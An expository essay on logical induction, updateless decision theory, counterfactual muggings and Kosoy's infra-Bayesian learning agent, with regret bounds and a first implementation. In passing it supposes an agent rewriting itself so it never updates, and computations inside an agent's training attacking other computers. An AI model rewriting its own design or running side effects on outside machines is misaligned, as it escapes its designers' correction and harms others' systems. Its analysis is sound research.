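Logical induction, which appeared seven years after Dai's post, assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time. Every statement in a formal language has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. As a slow process proves theorems one after another, the reasoner sets a price for every share each day, and that price is its probability for the statement. The reasoner is a logical inductor if, roughly, no trading strategy that a fast program can compute makes unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

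Suppose the reasoner kept pricing "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents for ever larger n, and a trader sold one share for each n. If about a tenth of the digits are sevens, the trader would gain 10 cents per share on average, and its profits would grow without limit. The prices therefore have to settle near 10 cents, unless some fast program can predict the digits. Prices can also become accurate before a proof is found. If a program only returns numbers in a certain range, traders who bet on this profit until the prices reflect it, which may be long before anyone can run the program on the relevant inputs.

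Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets this standard, though they call it a partial solution. It uses resources inefficiently, its guarantees are about the long run, and it provides no way to decide what is worth thinking about.

A logical inductor seems a natural candidate for Dai's mathematical intuition, and *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes two problems with using one to make decisions. One concerns actions that the agent never takes. Suppose the agent chooses between $5 and $10, and one trader owns most of the money in the inductor's market. The trader bets that taking the $10 would yield nothing, with the bet cancelled if the agent takes the $5. The agent uses the market's prices as its probabilities, so it takes the $5. The trader therefore loses nothing and can make the same bet the next day.

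The agent could test its neglected options by occasionally acting at random, but a random act can have different consequences from a deliberate one. In a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it, the agent's random defections are unconnected to the opponent's predictions, so they get it a better result than cooperating would. The agent learns to defect, the opponent learns to expect this, and both end up worse off.

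The other obstacle is that a logical inductor has no prior for an updateless agent to return to. Suppose Omega runs a counterfactual mugging on a digit of π instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it is even, Omega pays the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid had the digit been odd. If the agent's probability for "even" is p, paying is better when 10,000p exceeds 100(1 − p), which is when p is above about 0.01.

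The digit is odd. A good logical inductor prices "even" at around 50 cents until it can calculate the digit, and at almost nothing afterwards. Whether the agent pays therefore depends on which day's prices it uses. If it uses today's prices, it refuses. It could use the first day's prices, but those may be nearly arbitrary, because the guarantees hold only in the long run. Logical induction provides no rule for choosing the right day in between.

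Choosing a day would not be enough either. A Bayesian's later beliefs are its earlier ones conditioned on its observations, so it can decide at the start what to do after each possible observation. A logical inductor's future prices come from trading that the early reasoner doesn't have time to simulate. The early reasoner would therefore have to hand control to a program that will have learned more mathematics than it has, rather than choose a policy it understands.

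One attempted repair used a universal inductor, which is roughly a logical inductor that is given no theorems and learns about a theory by conditioning on its axioms. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* explains that this gives a prior over which logical theory holds, when the repair needed a prior over what computations output. The inductor's traders include programs that calculate π. Given enough of the early digits, its limiting probabilities for the correct later digits are close to 1, so it can't represent an agent that doesn't yet know them.

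### Paying for ever

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* shows that even if somebody found a suitable prior, which gives "odd" and "even" a probability of one half each, the updateless agent would still have a problem if Omega kept coming back. Every week, forever, Omega asks for $100 and refers to the same digit of π. If the digit had been even, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on "odd".

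Under the prior, a policy of paying gains an average of $4,950 every week, as in the single mugging. This figure does not change from week to week, so the agent always pays, no matter how often it calculates the digit and checks the result. After ten years it has given away $52,000 for the sake of a mathematically impossible case.

The essay argues that the unusual problem of Omega's visits is a symptom of a common one. An agent that has to learn what sort of world it lives in needs a broad prior, which includes many strange worlds. One of the essay's examples is Lizard World, where lizards reward agents whose policy is to update on what they see. Suppose the prior gives Earth and Lizard World equal weight. A policy of paying in a single counterfactual mugging gains $4,950 on average on Earth, and a policy of refusing earns $6,000 in Lizard World. Weighted by the prior, paying is worth $2,475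 and refusing $3,000, so the agent refuses on Earth, no matter how much evidence it has that there are no lizards.

The standard conclusion that an updateless agent pays therefore assumes a prior that contains the mugging and little else that matters. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* argues more broadly that updateless agents probably do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they can remain trapped by a bad prior.

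Eventual Learning, a condition discussed in the essay on open-minded agents, requires an agent at time t to act as an updateless agent would if its prior were the beliefs it had reached by some earlier time f(t). The gap between t and f(t) can be large, but f(t) must grow without limit, so the agent eventually takes account of everything it learns.

For example, let f(t) be half the agent's age. Suppose the agent calculates the digit when it is 52 weeks old, and Omega starts calling that same week. The agent pays $5,200 over the next 52 weeks, then stops at 104 weeks because its prior now includes the digit. If Omega instead tossed a new coin every week, the agent's prior would always predate the toss, so the agent would keep paying and profit overall.

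An obvious objection is that the agent can foresee this. By its beliefs at 52 weeks, its older self will be making a mistake by refusing, so it has a motive to rewrite itself as an agent that never updates. The essay answers that nobody has proved that an updateless agent would keep its own design either. If we can see that a broad prior stops an agent from learning, the agent can see it too. The essay also considers an AI that is supposed to use its designers' prior and has narrowed down what that prior is to two candidates. If the AI can find out which one is right, the designers want it to switch to that one and stop making concessions to the other.

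That reply works well for Lizard World, whose prior nobody would endorse on reflection, but less well for the digit. Half is a sensible probability for a digit one hasn't calculated, and the agent that keeps paying made no error in adopting that probability. The essay doesn't firmly endorse Eventual Learning as a requirement of rationality. It also sketches an alternative in which the hypotheses in the prior bargain over the policy. A hypothesis that agrees to lose $100 once, as part of a larger deal, might not agree to lose it every week forever.

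### Learning about logic but not about physics

Kosoy agrees that no agent can be updateless about everything and still learn. Her solution is for the agent to keep its prior about physics but learn about logic.

The division exists because physical mistakes can be irreversible. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* explains this in terms of regret, which is the agent's expected loss minus the lowest expected loss that any policy could have achieved in the same environment. A set of environments is learnable if a single policy brings regret down to zero in all of them as the agent's horizon gets longer. For example, a set might contain two environments, one where going left on the first move leads to heaven and going right leads to hell, and one where the reverse is true. Either move gives the agent the worst possible regret in one of them, so the set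 is not learnable. The first move is a trap. The real world also has traps, such as death, so an agent there has to rely on its prior.

Calculations are more forgiving. If a program turns out to be uninformative, the agent can run another, and it has lost only some computing time. Kosoy's sketch of a learning agent uses this. It has three parts, a Simulator, a Learner and a Controller, which work as follows:

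1. The Learner tells the Simulator, a general-purpose computer, which programs to start and stop.
2. The Simulator runs them and reports the results.
3. After a training period of length τ, the Learner writes a program for the Controller.
4. The Controller, which is connected to the agent's sensors and limbs, runs this program and acts.

Suppose the agent has to deliver parcels. Its beliefs about physics are a fixed rule that gives an imprecise belief about manifest facts for every computational universe. The agent doesn't know which delivery plan is best according to this rule, because working that out takes a lot of calculation. The Learner has the Simulator run rough simulations of different plans, then gives the Controller the plan that does best. The agent is learning which computational universe to apply the rule to.

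Philosophers have long doubted that a sharp line separates learning mathematics from learning about the world. An agent might, for example, find the digit of π in a printed table. Kosoy's design separates the two during training by giving the Learner only the results of computations and sending observations of the outside world only to the Controller.

Kosoy measures regret in computational time, meaning the length τ of the training period. For each τ, one compares the agent's expected loss with what it would have been if the Learner had followed the best policy for that length of training and kept its behaviour for all shorter lengths unchanged. The agent learns a hypothesis about mathematics if, when that hypothesis is true, regret vanishes as computational time grows. Because the comparison treats each length separately, Kosoy doesn't have to worry about traps in computational time. The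 agent doesn't need to learn anything about programs that never halt.

The Learner must also be able to choose at random. Suppose it wants to know how well a plan does across a million simulated days but can run only a thousand. If it runs every thousandth day, a worst-case reasoner must consider that the plan might succeed on exactly those days and fail on all the others. A random sample is extremely unlikely to be that misleading. But if the universe contains enough copies of the agent, some copy will draw even an extremely unlikely sample. Kosoy therefore relaxes the standard and counts a way of choosing at random as good if it is close to one with a low loss.

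### The side effects that the agent ignores

Running a program has side effects. It uses electricity and may interfere with other machines. If the program simulates miserable people, running it may add directly to the agent's loss. During training, Kosoy's agent ignores both kinds of side effect. It considers which program the Controller will run, but not how that program is implemented.

Kosoy's practical reason is that learning requires unlimited experiments, which an agent usually couldn't run if it were held responsible for their side effects. Her other reason is fairness. Critics of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory objected that Omega could reward irrational agents. Yudkowsky answered that a decision problem is fair only if the outcome depends on what the agent decides and not on how it decides. Kosoy applies the same principle to the agent's experiments, which are part of its thinking.

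She considers the danger that something inside the training calculations might exploit the effects the agent ignores, for instance by attacking other computers. She thinks this is unlikely, because nothing in training receives observations that it could learn this from.

The appeal to fairness is a reasonable way to choose a standard for judging decision theories. It is much less convincing when the side effect is a simulated person's suffering, which is just as bad if it happens during the agent's thinking.

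### What Kosoy expects the agent to do

Kosoy expects her agent to refuse to pay if Omega repeats the mugging in computational time and uses the same digit indefinitely. She expects it to pay if Omega uses a new digit every time or changes the digit after a fixed number of rounds.

The reason may be the difference in long-run totals. Over 100 different digits, half of them odd, an agent that always pays loses 50 × $100 = $5,000 and gains 50 × $10,000 = $500,000. Over 100 rounds on a single odd digit, it loses $10,000 and gains nothing. An agent that learns which policy does better will therefore pay in the first case and refuse in the second. Kosoy doesn't specify exactly what makes a digit "new". If Omega used a second digit that could be computed from the first by a simple formula, the agent might already know the second digit when Omega asked.

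These verdicts match those of Eventual Learning for digits, but the two proposals seem to give different ones for physical coins. If Omega refers to the same coin toss every week, an agent that keeps its prior about physics should go on paying, whereas an agent that satisfies Eventual Learning stops. Lizard World is also a hypothesis about physics, so only a prior that gives it little weight would protect Kosoy's agent from it. Kosoy nevertheless believes that her criterion implies something like Eventual Learning, though she hasn't proved it.

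### Regret bounds and a first implementation

Mathematicians evaluate learning agents with regret bounds, which are proven limits on how fast an agent's regret can grow. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* called the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents "pretty weak". That was still fair two years ago, but Appel and Kosoy (2025) have since proved much stronger guarantees in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*.

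In their setting, an agent makes T decisions and receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each. A model M gives a set of probability distributions for each action a, and nature may pick any member of the set each time, even in response to what the agent has done before. Let f(a) be the worst expected reward for a under M. The agent's regret is

max over environments consistent with M of ( T · max over a of f(a) − expected total reward )

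For the two-armed slot machine, the best guaranteed reward was 0.4 per pull, or 400 over 1,000 pulls. An agent that expects 380 in the worst environment has a regret of 20. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best guaranteed reward rather than the best action in hindsight, because regret measured in hindsight can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.

The agent isn't told which model is true and has to learn this from a given class. One of the cases that Appel and Kosoy work out is an environment with S states and A actions, in which the agent plays T episodes of H steps each. Leaving out logarithmic factors, its regret grows no faster than

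H · √(S³ · A · T)

The average regret per episode therefore shrinks as 1/√T, so quadrupling the number of episodes halves it. The best earlier bound on total regret grew with the two-thirds power of T. The new algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one could also achieve √T growth.

The algorithm predicts by imitating a prediction market, in which the models bet and gain or lose influence according to how they do. The models resemble the traders in logical induction. Kosoy finds it encouraging that two theories that came from thinking about logical uncertainty fit together. She thinks a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty also requires a theory of how an agent should reason about its own reasoning.

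In 2026 Aryal and colleagues published the first working program for an infra-Bayesian learner. Its results on slot machines show the benefit and the drawback of worst-case reasoning. They also tested it on a small version of Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the open box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the predictor is right with probability q, taking one box yields an average of 10q dollars and taking both yields 11 − 10q, so one box is better when q is above 0.55. The program chose correctly above and below this value, but it had been given the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. The program handles only problems in which the agent's actions don't change the state of the world. Its regret bounds are still proportional to the number of rounds, so they don't guarantee that its average regret shrinks.

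These results are about agents that receive observations from an environment outside themselves. Neither the theorems nor the program involves Γ, manifest facts or the bridge transform. In April 2025 Ogren called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest hole in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and no regret bound for a physicalist agent appears to have been published since. Kosoy's three-part design suggests what such a bound could measure, but she hasn't proved that any agent can meet that standard. The design also assumes that every hypothesis splits neatly into a belief about mathematics and a rule for physics. The 2021 theory defines the bridge transform only for finite lists of programs, but a Learner with ever more computing time will eventually try to run more programs than any finite list contains. Kosoy has sketched a mathematical structure that might support the infinite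 case.
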